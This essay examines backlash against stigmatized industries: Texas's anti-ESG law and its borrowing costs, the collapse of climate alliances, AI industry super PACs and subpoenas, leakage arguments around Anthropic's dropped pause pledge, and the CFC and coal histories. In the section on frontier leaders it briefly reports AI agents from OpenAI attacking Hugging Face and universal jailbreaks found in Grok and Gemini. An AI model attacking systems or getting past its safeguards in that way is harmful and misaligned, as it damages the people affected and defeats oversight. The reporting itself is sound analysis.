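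Suppose an investment firm will not buy oil shares. The state comptroller, an elected official who manages Texas's finances, deals with it in three steps:

1. The comptroller looks at public information and may ask the firm to confirm in writing that it does not boycott energy companies. A firm that fails to confirm this within 60 days is presumed to be a boycotter, and the comptroller does not have to believe one that does.
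2. The comptroller puts the firm on a public blacklist and sends the list to five state pension systems and the fund that supports Texas schools.
3. Those funds give the firm 90 days to stop. If it refuses, they must sell its shares, unless selling would probably lose them money.

The law also covers public contracts. A company with ten or more employees that wants a contract worth over $100,000 must promise not to boycott fossil fuels while the contract lasts.

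On paper, the law lets a bank turn down a coal mine because it expects the mine to fail, but not because it thinks coal is wrong. The law therefore penalizes the motive that divestment campaigners try to create. In practice, the comptroller also blacklisted companies that said they had ordinary business reasons.

### What the laws cost Texas borrowers

Texas cities and school districts borrow by selling bonds. A bank called an underwriter buys the bonds and resells them to investors, and borrowers usually pay less interest when several banks compete. SB 13 and SB 19, a similar law protecting gun companies, took effect in September 2021. Five of the largest underwriters then left the Texas market: JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and Fidelity. They had been handling about 35% of the state's municipal debt.

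Garrett and Ivanov measured how much each borrower had relied on those five banks between 2007 and 2016. Pflugerville's school district, near Austin, had used them for about 70% of its borrowing, while Mesquite's, near Dallas, had never used them. If losing the banks raised borrowing costs, the increase should have been larger in places like Pflugerville.

For years, Texas borrowers that relied mostly on the five banks had paid about the same rates as other Texas borrowers. After September 2021 they paid about 0.38 percentage points more, a large increase when the average rate was only 2%. Garrett and Ivanov found a similar result when they compared Texas borrowers with borrowers in other states that used the same banks. Bond auctions for the affected borrowers also drew fewer bidders, which suggests that the remaining banks had less reason to offer a good price.

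Averaged over every dollar that Texas municipalities borrowed, the increase in interest was about 0.144 percentage points. They borrowed $31.8 billion in the first eight months, through bonds with an average duration of 11 years, which is roughly how long the extra interest applies.

$31.8 billion × 0.00144 × 11 ≈ $504 million

If the borrowers repaid every bond at the earliest permitted date, the cost would be about $284 million.

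The figure covers both laws, and Garrett and Ivanov thought the gun law was aimed at four of the five banks. IEEFA's *Court ruling on Texas anti-ESG law may save state from self-inflicted economic* (2026) therefore attributes up to $500 million in costs to SB 13 too readily. The cost also may not have continued at the same rate. According to Brookings' *Gas, guns, and governments*, the banks began a limited return in May 2022, and the researchers could not tell whether the banks or the state had conceded.

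Other estimates also suggest that anti-ESG laws raise public costs. InvestmentNews' *Texas anti-ESG laws costing state more than $700M, study says* covers a later study that used a different method and a broader definition of costs. In Oklahoma, university economists estimated that a similar law raised municipal borrowing costs by 0.59 percentage points. The American Energy Institute, which defends these laws, calls the Oklahoma study flawed, according to Bond Case Briefs (2024). These figures don't measure whether the laws made it easier for oil and gas companies to get credit, which is what supporters wanted.

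The five banks initially gave up business rather than change their policies. They could do this because Texas accounted for only 7.7% of their municipal bond bids, compared with 21.1% for other underwriters. A smaller bank that depended on Texas would have found it much harder to keep its policies.

### Unconstitutional, then back in force

In February 2026, Judge Alan Albright ruled SB 13 unconstitutional and barred Texas from enforcing it. He found that the law's phrase "any action" intended to penalize fossil fuel companies could include speaking about climate risk or joining a protest. One blacklisted firm, Etho Capital, had taken part in a climate strike in 2019. Albright also found the law so vague that companies could not tell how to get off the list.

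Texas appealed, and on 29 May three Fifth Circuit judges suspended the district judge's order in a single sentence (*American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar*, 2026). Judge James Ho wrote separately that the law "is about spending, not speech", and that a state may refuse to invest in funds that discriminate, just as the federal government refuses to fund colleges that do. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Can Bar Agency Investment in Fossil Fuel Boycotting Firms* (2026) noted that the other two judges, both appointed by Democrats, joined the order but not his reasoning. *Texas resumes enforcing fossil fuel 'boycotter' law after appeals court action* (Pierog, 2026) reported in early June that Texas was enforcing the law again. The law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out that the appeals court had not decided whether the law was constitutional.

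Ho is right that a state can choose where to put its money, but his argument is weaker when officials use the blacklist to influence which groups a company belongs to. The comptroller had said publicly that companies could get off the list by leaving associations that promote sustainable investing.

The November elections may matter more than the appeal. Republicans lost the governorship and every other statewide race (Klibanoff 2026, *Democrats seize power in Texas, ending decades of GOP dominance*). Sarah Eckhardt will be the first Democratic comptroller in decades (Serrano 2026, *Sarah Eckhardt defeats Don Huffines to become Texas comptroller*). The law would still require her to keep a blacklist, but she would have a lot of freedom over whom to include. The new attorney general could go further and drop the appeal, which would restore Albright's ban. A final ruling striking down the law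 would be harder to reverse than a short blacklist, which a later comptroller could refill.

### How BlackRock got off the list

In August 2022 Texas's comptroller, Glenn Hegar, put ten firms on his first blacklist of fossil fuel boycotters, including BlackRock, the world's largest investment manager (Texas Public Radio, 2022). BlackRock was an odd choice, because its funds owned huge stakes in oil companies, but its chief executive, Larry Fink, had become Wall Street's best-known advocate of climate-conscious investing. In 2024 the state took back $8.5 billion that BlackRock had been managing, and complained of the firm's "dominant and persistent leadership in the ESG movement" (ImpactAlpha's *Texas boots Blackrock, saddling Texans with the costs of its campaign*).

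The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Hegar removed BlackRock from the list in June 2025, after it had left two climate initiatives, and called this a "meaningful victory". BlackRock has since tried to improve its standing in Texas. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) reports that Fink joined Governor Greg Abbott in Waco in May 2026 to announce a $30 million gift for training electricians. Texas needs electricians to build data centres, and BlackRock is investing heavily in data centres and the gas plants that power them. The AI boom has therefore given BlackRock a way to be useful to a state that once shunned it.

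### Climate pledges as a cartel

In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued three giant investment managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which own large stakes in competing coal companies. The states alleged that the firms had used those stakes, along with shared climate commitments, to press the companies to mine less coal, and that this raised electricity prices. The firms denied it. Texas took BlackRock off its blacklist in June 2025, but the lawsuit continued, and in August a federal judge let most of it go ahead.

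The accusation is awkward for anyone who wants an industry to shrink voluntarily, because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less, even for a good reason. But coal output had been falling for years, largely because natural gas was cheap, so the states still have to show that the investors contributed to the decline.

Similar threats helped break up the net-zero alliances, groups of financial companies that had promised to help cut greenhouse gas emissions to net zero by 2050.

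| Alliance | Important departures | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | Munich Re left in March 2023, citing antitrust risk; others followed, some after a warning letter from 23 state attorneys general | Closed in 2024 |
| Investment managers | Vanguard left in December 2022 and BlackRock in January 2025 | Suspended its work days after BlackRock left, then planned a return with looser commitments |
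| Banks | The six largest American banks left between December 2024 and January 2025 | Closed in October 2025 |

### Laws or oil prices

Anti-ESG politicians take credit for this retreat, but financial companies also had commercial reasons for it. Energy prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2022 the energy companies in the S&P 500 returned about 66%, while the index as a whole lost 18%, so a fund that avoided oil did badly. Higher interest rates then hurt wind and solar companies, which borrow heavily to build.

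BlackRock's voting record suggests that energy prices mattered. The company backed 47% of environmental and social shareholder proposals in the year to June 2021. In May 2022, three months before Texas blacklisted it, BlackRock said it would support fewer climate proposals, partly because of the war in Ukraine's effect on energy supplies. By 2024 its support had fallen to about 4%.

Investors in the United States began withdrawing more money from sustainable funds than they put in towards the end of 2022, while European funds kept attracting money for about two more years. Prices alone do not explain this difference, since oil was expensive on both continents and only the United States had anti-ESG laws.

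The laws and lawsuits probably did most to break up the alliances. BlackRock said on leaving that its memberships had led to legal inquiries from public officials, and a public pledge made alongside competitors is easy to attack in court. But state laws alone were not enough, since the biggest American banks stayed in their alliance for more than three years after SB 13 passed and left only after Donald Trump had won the presidency. Changes in returns probably did more than the laws and lawsuits to persuade fund managers to hold oil again.

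### The AI industry's super PACs

AI companies and their investors have mostly fought back through elections. Leading the Future, the largest super PAC focused on AI, started in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Super PACs are political committees in the US that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The first candidate it set out to defeat was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law.

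The newsletter Obsolete, which is very critical of OpenAI, describes some of Leading the Future's methods. Brockman gave the group $25 million. Marketing agencies working for its sister nonprofit, Build American AI, offered influencers deals such as $5,000 a video to present Chinese AI as a threat. A contractor was also caught using AI-generated "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future said that it had not known and that the contractor no longer worked for it.

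OpenAI says it does not fund or direct Leading the Future and that Brockman gave his own money. Obsolete doubts that the distinction matters much, and quotes a policy strategist who says congressional staff routinely treat the group's demands as OpenAI's. The company's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, helped set up the group, though he says he is not involved in its daily work.

AI companies' political money has gone to both sides of the fight over regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation and is unconnected with the pollster Public First. An allied super PAC spent more than $1 million supporting Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina who narrowly won her primary in March. Meta committed about $65 million to its own super PACs, mainly for state elections. Tobacco companies were rarely this divided.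 Anthropic's donation may help regulation pass, but it also makes a frontier developer look like a respectable partner in writing the rules, which works against efforts to stigmatize the whole industry.

### Overriding the states

Much of this money has gone into a fight over whether federal law should override state AI laws (pre-emption). In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with rules he considered burdensome.

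An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so AI companies still need Congress to override state rules. Their case for one national standard is reasonable because fifty different sets of safety tests would be expensive and hurt small developers most. But the content of that standard matters a great deal. Tobacco companies persuaded many state legislatures to pass weak smoking laws that stopped cities from passing stronger ones. In August 2026, the campaign group Public Citizen accused AI companies of hypocrisy for warning about cyberattacks after blocking regulation (Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026)).

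### Subpoenas and a suit over slowing down

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to several nonprofits that had criticized it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said a sheriff's deputy had brought one to his home. OpenAI wanted his private messages about a California AI safety bill. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, also received a subpoena. OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk and said it wanted to know whether he was funding its critics. It had some reason to ask, because Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side of the case, but messages about a state bill had little to do with the lawsuit. Even a small nonprofit with nothing to hide can spend a lot of time and money answering a subpoena.

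In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Although the industry is the defendant here, the legal theory closely resembles the one Texas used over coal, because the plaintiffs in both cases describe shared restraint as a plot to give customers less.

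The subscribers seem to have the weaker case, because the investment managers had signed joint commitments, whereas executives who say similar things in public have not necessarily agreed on anything. The suit could still discourage the cooperation that many campaigners want. One company can lawfully pause alone, but it would fall behind its rivals, and a pact with them is the option antitrust law is most likely to forbid. Dario Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let companies discuss safety. A law requiring every developer to slow down would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with one another.

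### Whether a backlash is a good sign

Companies spend money to defeat even ordinary taxes and safety rules that carry no stigma, so an industry's political spending does not prove that it is losing. Investors with billions of dollars in AI can easily afford $125 million to protect their investment, and the spending shows only that they think regulation is possible. SB 13 gives some support to the claim, which campaigners often make, that an industry fights back only when it is losing. Texas legislators probably would not have written a law against bankers' disapproval if they had thought that disapproval was harmless.

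How AI groups spend their money is more revealing. Obsolete reports that an earlier cryptocurrency super PAC, which Lehane also helped to organize, never mentioned cryptocurrency in its attacks. If AI groups avoid mentioning AI in their advertisements, they probably think that voters dislike it. It would be stronger evidence if candidates in close races began treating AI money as tainted and returning it. Many American politicians have pledged to refuse donations from fossil fuel companies. OpenAI's efforts to distance itself from Leading the Future suggest that the company, or at least its staff, is embarrassed by the group's hardball politics rather than by building AI.

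Texas may soon show whether disapproval of fossil fuels persisted under its anti-ESG law, SB 13. If the state stops enforcing the law and banks tighten their limits on oil and gas lending again, the law had been suppressing that disapproval. If they keep lending, the disapproval was probably weak, or higher returns had already overcome it. Researchers would need to examine the loans, because a bank may still be following a climate policy it no longer discusses publicly.

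## When respectable owners leave and others take over

When disapproval persuades a bank to stop lending or a company to leave an oil field, someone who is harder to embarrass may take its place. The share of the stopped activity that reappears elsewhere is called leakage. An owner can sell its dirtiest assets to a company few people have heard of, a manufacturer can look for customers in countries with weaker rules, and rivals can expand to fill the gap a cautious firm leaves. AI developers mostly point to rivals when they explain why they keep building a technology they call dangerous.

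### When a cut does more harm than good

Leakage can cancel or reverse a campaign's success, depending on how much of the activity comes back and how harmful the replacement is.

**Illustration, with invented numbers.** Suppose a company cuts its harmful activity by an amount *C*. Others replace a share *L* of it, and each unit they add does *k* times as much harm as the old one. Then:

net reduction in harm = *C*(1 − *Lk*)

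If *C* is 100 units and *L* is 0.6, others add back 60 units. If those units are as harmful as the ones they replace (*k* = 1), harm falls by 40. If they are twice as harmful (*k* = 2), they do as much damage as 120 of the old units, and harm rises by 20. The cut increases total harm once *k* exceeds 1/*L*, which here is about 1.67.

| Share replaced (*L*) | Net reduction if *k* = 1 | Net reduction if *k* = 2 | Cut backfires if *k* exceeds |
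|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70 | 40 | 3.33 |
| 0.6 | 40 | −20 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0 | −100 | 1 |

### Selling the plant instead of closing it

Selling a factory changes who runs it, unlike a university's sale of oil shares, which leaves the same managers in charge of the wells. The buyer usually intends to keep the factory running, so *L* is close to 1 and the effect on pollution depends almost entirely on how the buyer runs it.

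Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, used data from the US Environmental Protection Agency to study American companies' sales of polluting plants. Companies under environmental pressure sold these plants to firms that faced less pressure, often their existing suppliers, customers or joint-venture partners. Pollution did not fall afterwards, but the sellers got better ESG ratings, had lower compliance costs and promoted their sustainable policies on calls with investors. Most of these patterns did not appear when companies sold clean plants, so Duchin and colleagues attribute them to environmental pressure rather than to the ordinary reasons for selling a factory.

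The buyers in that study did not obviously run the plants worse, but a Nigerian oil field did more flaring after it was sold, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Oil and gas M&A is undermining the energy transition*. In January 2021 Shell, TotalEnergies and Eni transferred the Umuechem field to Trans-Niger Oil and Gas, which had private equity backing and no climate commitments. Average weekly flaring, the burning of unwanted gas, then more than quadrupled. But Energy Voice reports that the field had no routine flaring between 2013 and the sale, so the increase probably started from a low level.

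The Environmental Defense Fund had looked for high-risk deals and tracked only four sites this closely, so Umuechem may not be typical. In a wider and more systematic count, it found 298 deals, worth $144.9 billion, that moved assets from companies with commitments on flaring to companies without them. The count doesn't measure extra emissions, and some of the commitments may never have meant much. It also found assets moving from listed companies to private ones, which usually publish less and have no public shareholders for campaigners to lobby.

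Coal companies have faced the same choice. Anglo American spun off its South African coal mines in 2021 as a new company, Thungela, which kept mining and later bought a controlling stake in an Australian mine. BHP failed to get an acceptable offer for its Mount Arthur mine in New South Wales, and in 2022 said it would keep the mine until closing it in 2030. Someone who wants less coal should prefer BHP's decision, but an investor who judges companies by whether they own coal mines would favor Anglo American. Campaigners can avoid this mistake by asking companies to close dirty assets rather than sell them or spin them off.

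### Cigarettes in poorer countries

As Americans smoked less, cigarette companies looked for customers abroad. In the 1980s the US government threatened trade sanctions against Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Thailand for keeping American cigarettes out. The economists Frank Chaloupka and Adit Laixuthai later estimated that opening these markets had raised cigarette consumption per person by nearly 10% by 1991. In 2008 Altria spun off its foreign business as Philip Morris International, a separate company run from Switzerland and less exposed to American lawsuits. About four in five of the world's tobacco users now live in low- and middle-income countries.

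This expansion is weak evidence of leakage. A smoker who quits in Ohio doesn't cause anyone in Manila to start. The companies would have wanted Asian customers even if Americans had kept smoking, though shrinking sales at home may have made them try harder. Smokers in China consume more than two fifths of the world's cigarettes and buy nearly all of them from a state monopoly that American campaigns didn't affect.

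Governments in poorer countries could also protect themselves. Thailand lost a trade ruling in 1990 and had to let foreign cigarettes in, but it kept its ban on advertising them. The share of adults worldwide who use tobacco has fallen from about a third in 2000 to about a fifth. That could not have happened if campaigns in rich countries had only moved smoking elsewhere.

### When rivals replace only part of it

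If California leaves a barrel of oil underground, the world price rises very slightly, so other producers pump a little more and drivers burn a little less. Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute estimated in 2018 that world consumption would fall by 0.4 to 0.8 barrels for each barrel left in the ground. Other producers would replace the rest, which puts *L* between 0.2 and 0.6. Much Californian crude also takes a lot of energy to extract, so the oil that replaces it may be cleaner.

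Sometimes little of the activity driven out of one place moves to another. Green and Vallee found that coal companies whose banks pulled out could replace little of the lost credit. Surveys led by Ute Mons in Ireland, France, Germany and the Netherlands found that more smokers kept their homes smoke-free after smoking bans than before, though opponents had warned that people who could not smoke in pubs would smoke more at home, near their children. Smokers seem to have changed their minds about where smoking was acceptable.

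Estimates like the one for Californian oil assume that everyone else's attitudes stay the same. A norm can change those attitudes, so if the stigma also reaches rivals, they may replace less of the lost output than they would after an ordinary production cut.

### "If we stop, someone worse will build it"

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that in 2023 Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not keep its models' risks acceptable. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would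 set the pace".

The argument has three premises:

1. If careful developers stop, careless ones will take the lead.
2. The companies now in the lead are more careful than those that would replace them.
3. Having careful companies in the lead improves the outcome.

In the illustration's terms, Anthropic claims that *L* is near 1 and *k* is well above 1, and that its departure would therefore do harm.

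### Who would take the lead

The most likely careless successors are Chinese companies and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models trail closed ones by looking up when a closed model first reached each open model's score. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, covers general ability and hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

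| Source | Models | How far behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model (Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best American open-weight model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight models, hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight models, hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
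| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

Some of these figures may understate how far the followers are behind. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for as easily. A few months can also be a big difference when models improve quickly. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

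If the leading American companies all stopped today, someone else would probably match their current models within a year. Going beyond those models would be harder. Followers can catch up through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, and by hiring people who know how the leaders work. With nobody ahead to copy, they would have to run the expensive experiments themselves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. The United States has also restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

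Higher investment has not kept American AI developers far ahead of Chinese ones. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that private investment in AI was 23 times higher in the United States than in China, yet the best American model was only 2.7% better than the best Chinese one. The gap may be small because catching up is much cheaper than leading, so it does not show that Chinese developers could lead on their present budgets.

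Whether scarce chips limit leakage depends on who stops. If Anthropic closed alone, OpenAI, Google and xAI could hire its staff and rent its data centres. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and its suppliers would want another customer. *L* would be close to 1, but OpenAI or Google would take the lead, not a careless newcomer. If all the American developers stopped together, export controls could keep much of their hardware away from Chinese companies, and *L* would be lower. The leakage argument is therefore much stronger against one company's resignation than against a law or treaty that binds them all.

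### Whether the leaders are more careful

For misuse, *k* is probably well above 1, because leading companies generally do more to prevent it. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or weapons-related biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.

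The leaders have a worse record of keeping control of their models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Such accidents may happen first at the leading companies because they run the most capable agents. The leaders also differ in how well they prevent misuse. The Next Web also reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards on many subjects) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

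Competition can also make a careful company less careful. Under Anthropic's old policy, the company might have had to pause if staff declared that a model had reached certain dangerous abilities. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not, though he doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable decision. His solution was to remove the promise to pause, which relieved the pressure but also removed a reason for outsiders to trust the company.

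### Whether it helps to have them in front

Karnofsky believes Anthropic's policy led the company to build stronger defences against jailbreaks than it would have otherwise. He has also found that governments are much more willing to require a safety practice if some developers already follow it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls this a "race to the top". He also argues that researchers need capable models to study, and that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

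But leading companies also speed up the ones behind them. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google declared a "code red" and rushed out a rival. Leaders also show followers what is possible and give them models whose outputs they can train on. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well in June 2026 as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had done in February, but without Anthropic's safeguards.

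AI differs from oil here because a developer that trains a better model makes its rivals' next model easier to build, while an oil company that pumps another barrel leaves slightly less demand for its rivals to meet. If followers depend heavily on the leaders, they would slow down when the leaders stopped and would take over later than today's gap of a few months suggests. Nobody has measured how strong this dependence is, and the case for staying in the race rests largely on it being weak.

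A careful leader could still justify its position by using its lead to go slower. Anthropic has announced that it will wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), but that is a very small part of a lead measured in months. Mowshowitz reads the company's share filing as a plan to have AI improve itself, with a warning that rivals will win if Anthropic doesn't.

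### An excuse anyone can use

OpenAI's founders wanted a safer alternative to Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to be even more careful, and Elon Musk later presented xAI as safer than either. Each had reason to think they would do better than existing developers, and each added another competitor. R.J. Reynolds could similarly defend making Camels by saying that its customers would otherwise buy Marlboros.

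The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and work faster. Someone who cares only about results should tell George to accept. Williams thought this advice ignored the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves. AI developers can reply that avoiding personal involvement in wrongdoing matters less when everyone's life is at stake, but that reply works only if their presence lowers the risk.

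An argument is not false just because a bad company uses it. It is fairer to judge a developer by whether it names the conditions under which it would stop, and Anthropic has partly done so. Its policy commits it to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety, provided it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If all competitors with such models have strong protections, Anthropic also promises to delay if necessary to match them. These are roughly the cases where *L* is low or *k* is near 1, so the policy follows from the argument. But Anthropic decides whether the conditions hold, and because so many rivals are close behind, it may never have to act on the first commitment.

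Karnofsky doubts that a respected company's exit would alarm the public enough to restrain its rivals. He expects a long period in which developers can prove neither that their models are safe nor that they are dangerous, and thinks a company that paused alone during that period would seem to be raising a false alarm. He adds that some competitors would treat the pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". But he accepts that a lone pause might one day be the best way to warn of the danger.

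On 6 December 2026 Amodei wrote that the US industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low", but said "we should try", because he thinks a global pause could give safety researchers at least another year or two. A company that keeps building only because others will not stop has good reason to lobby for rules that would stop everyone. Anthropic has donated to Public First Action, a pro-regulation group, which is some evidence that Anthropic means what it says.

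## Whether stigma has to wait for a cheap substitute

If every AI developer paused together, none could object that a rival would carry on. But people would still want what the industry sells. A sceptic of moral campaigns might say that people condemn a product only once they have a cheap substitute. On this view, British voters are willing to despise coal because gas and wind have replaced it as sources of electricity.

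The strong version of this claim is that most people will not condemn a product until they have a cheap substitute. A weaker version is that stigma can spread without a substitute, but spreads faster with one. Causation could also run the other way, with stigma and law pushing companies to develop a substitute they would otherwise have left in the laboratory.

### Spray cans and refrigerators

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronics. DuPont, the largest producer, sold them as Freon. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks dangerous ultraviolet light. DuPont asked the US government to wait two or three years for better evidence.

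Many consumers did not wait for DuPont to replace CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other big brands followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. DuPont complained that it had no replacement ready, but shoppers could buy a roll-on deodorant or a can with a different propellant. The revolt against aerosols therefore fits the strong version well.

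CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators. By the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had found several possible coolants, but all were too toxic or too expensive. The company stopped funding the research in the early 1980s, when the evidence against CFCs looked weaker and the public had lost interest. In 1985 British scientists discovered the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

In September 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs, although it expected the substitutes to cost five to ten times as much. A year later, governments agreed in Montreal to halve production by the end of the century. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont promised to stop making CFCs altogether.

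The law came before there was a cheap substitute. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that it had to, because customers would not pay five times as much for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs. DuPont also stood to gain from the law, because its CFCs were barely profitable and few rivals could make the substitutes.

DuPont's managers said that science alone had changed their minds. In its position statement, DuPont explains that it had expected any ozone loss to be gradual enough for research to come first. Greenpeace, in *Du Pont*, accuses the company of always having planned to control the market for replacements. That is hard to believe, because DuPont had stopped funding research on them. DuPont more likely saw the opportunity once regulation looked inevitable.

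The public hardly noticed the higher price, because coolant is a small part of what a refrigerator costs.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a $500 refrigerator contains $2 of CFCs. A substitute at five to ten times the price would cost $10 to $20, which would raise the refrigerator's price by $8 to $18, or 1.6% to 3.6%.

A substitute can therefore be expensive for the manufacturer and still cheap for the people whose approval matters. Some customers also found cheaper solutions than the ones DuPont had planned to sell them. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned production so that circuit boards didn't need cleaning.

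### Coal after its rivals became cheaper

Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026) estimates what electricity from a new American power plant costs over the plant's lifetime, without subsidies. The coal figures for 2009 and 2019 come from earlier editions.

| New plant | 2009 | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | about $110 | about $110 | $125 |
| Gas | $83 | $56 | $90 |
| Onshore wind | $135 | $41 | $68 |
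| Large-scale solar | $359 | $40 | $69 |

*Average cost per megawatt-hour*

Governments condemned coal after cheaper alternatives had become available. Gas was already cheaper than coal in 2009, wind became cheaper in about 2011, and solar did in about 2013. Bill McKibben called fossil fuels a rogue industry in 2012, and in 2017 governments founded the Powering Past Coal Alliance, whose members promise to phase out coal power.

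Most of the alliance's members had started giving up coal long before they condemned it. *Coal phase-out pledges follow peak coal* (Lægreid, Cherp and Jewell, 2023) examined countries that produce 99% of the world's coal power. Among members that used coal, more than 90% had reached their peak capacity at least five years before joining, and half had reached it at least twenty years before. *Prospects for powering past coal* (Jewell, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2019) found that members had less coal to give up and were richer and better governed than the countries that burn most of it. It estimated that the members' early closures would avoid 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 1/150 of what the world's existing coal plants were on course to emit.

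These findings suggest that governments condemn coal when they have little to lose. But cheap alternatives did not automatically make countries abandon it. Lægreid and colleagues found that countries reached peak coal at a steady rate from the 1970s onwards, even as wind and solar became cheaper.

Coal declined in the United States more because of price than because of stigma. The 2035 Initiative's *Targeted strategies for accelerating US coal plant retirements* attributes the plant closures since 2011 largely to economics. Ember's *Coal generation in OECD countries falls* (2024) describes a large American switch from coal to gas. Because gas is also a fossil fuel, campaigners against fossil fuels would not call that switch a victory for their norm.

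Coal's rivals have since lost some of their advantage. Canary Media's *The US coal fleet is running out of time and money* reported that by 2020 about three quarters of American coal plants cost more to run than new wind or solar plants would cost to build and run. Lazard now puts the cost of running an old coal plant at $34 to $69, compared with $37 to $99 for new wind, so many old plants are competitive again. These comparisons are rough, and EIA's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), from the US government's energy statistics office, calls them misleading as a guide to competitiveness, partly because solar panels produce nothing at night. But if coal regains its respectability as electricity demand grows, the strong version will look better.

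The history of solar power supports the claim that stigma can help make a substitute cheaper. In 2000 Germany guaranteed high prices to producers of solar electricity when it was still extremely expensive, and the resulting demand helped manufacturers cut their costs. German politicians wanted to replace nuclear power as well as coal, so stigma against coal was only part of the reason for the policy.

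### Giving people another reason to agree

A norm can attract people who care little about its moral purpose even when there is no cheap substitute. In *What Drives Norm Success*, Blondeel, Colgan and Van de Graaf (2019) compare the campaign to end fossil fuel subsidies with the campaign for divestment. They argue that each did best when its supporters presented it as the solution to a problem governments or investors already had.

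The call to end fossil fuel subsidies began in the 1980s as advice on balancing budgets, and environmental groups took it up in the late 1990s. In 2009, when the financial crisis had left governments short of money, the G20 group of large economies promised to phase the subsidies out. More than forty countries then began reforms. Blondeel and colleagues cite an estimate that fuel subsidies were $493 billion in 2014 and would have been $610 billion without these reforms.

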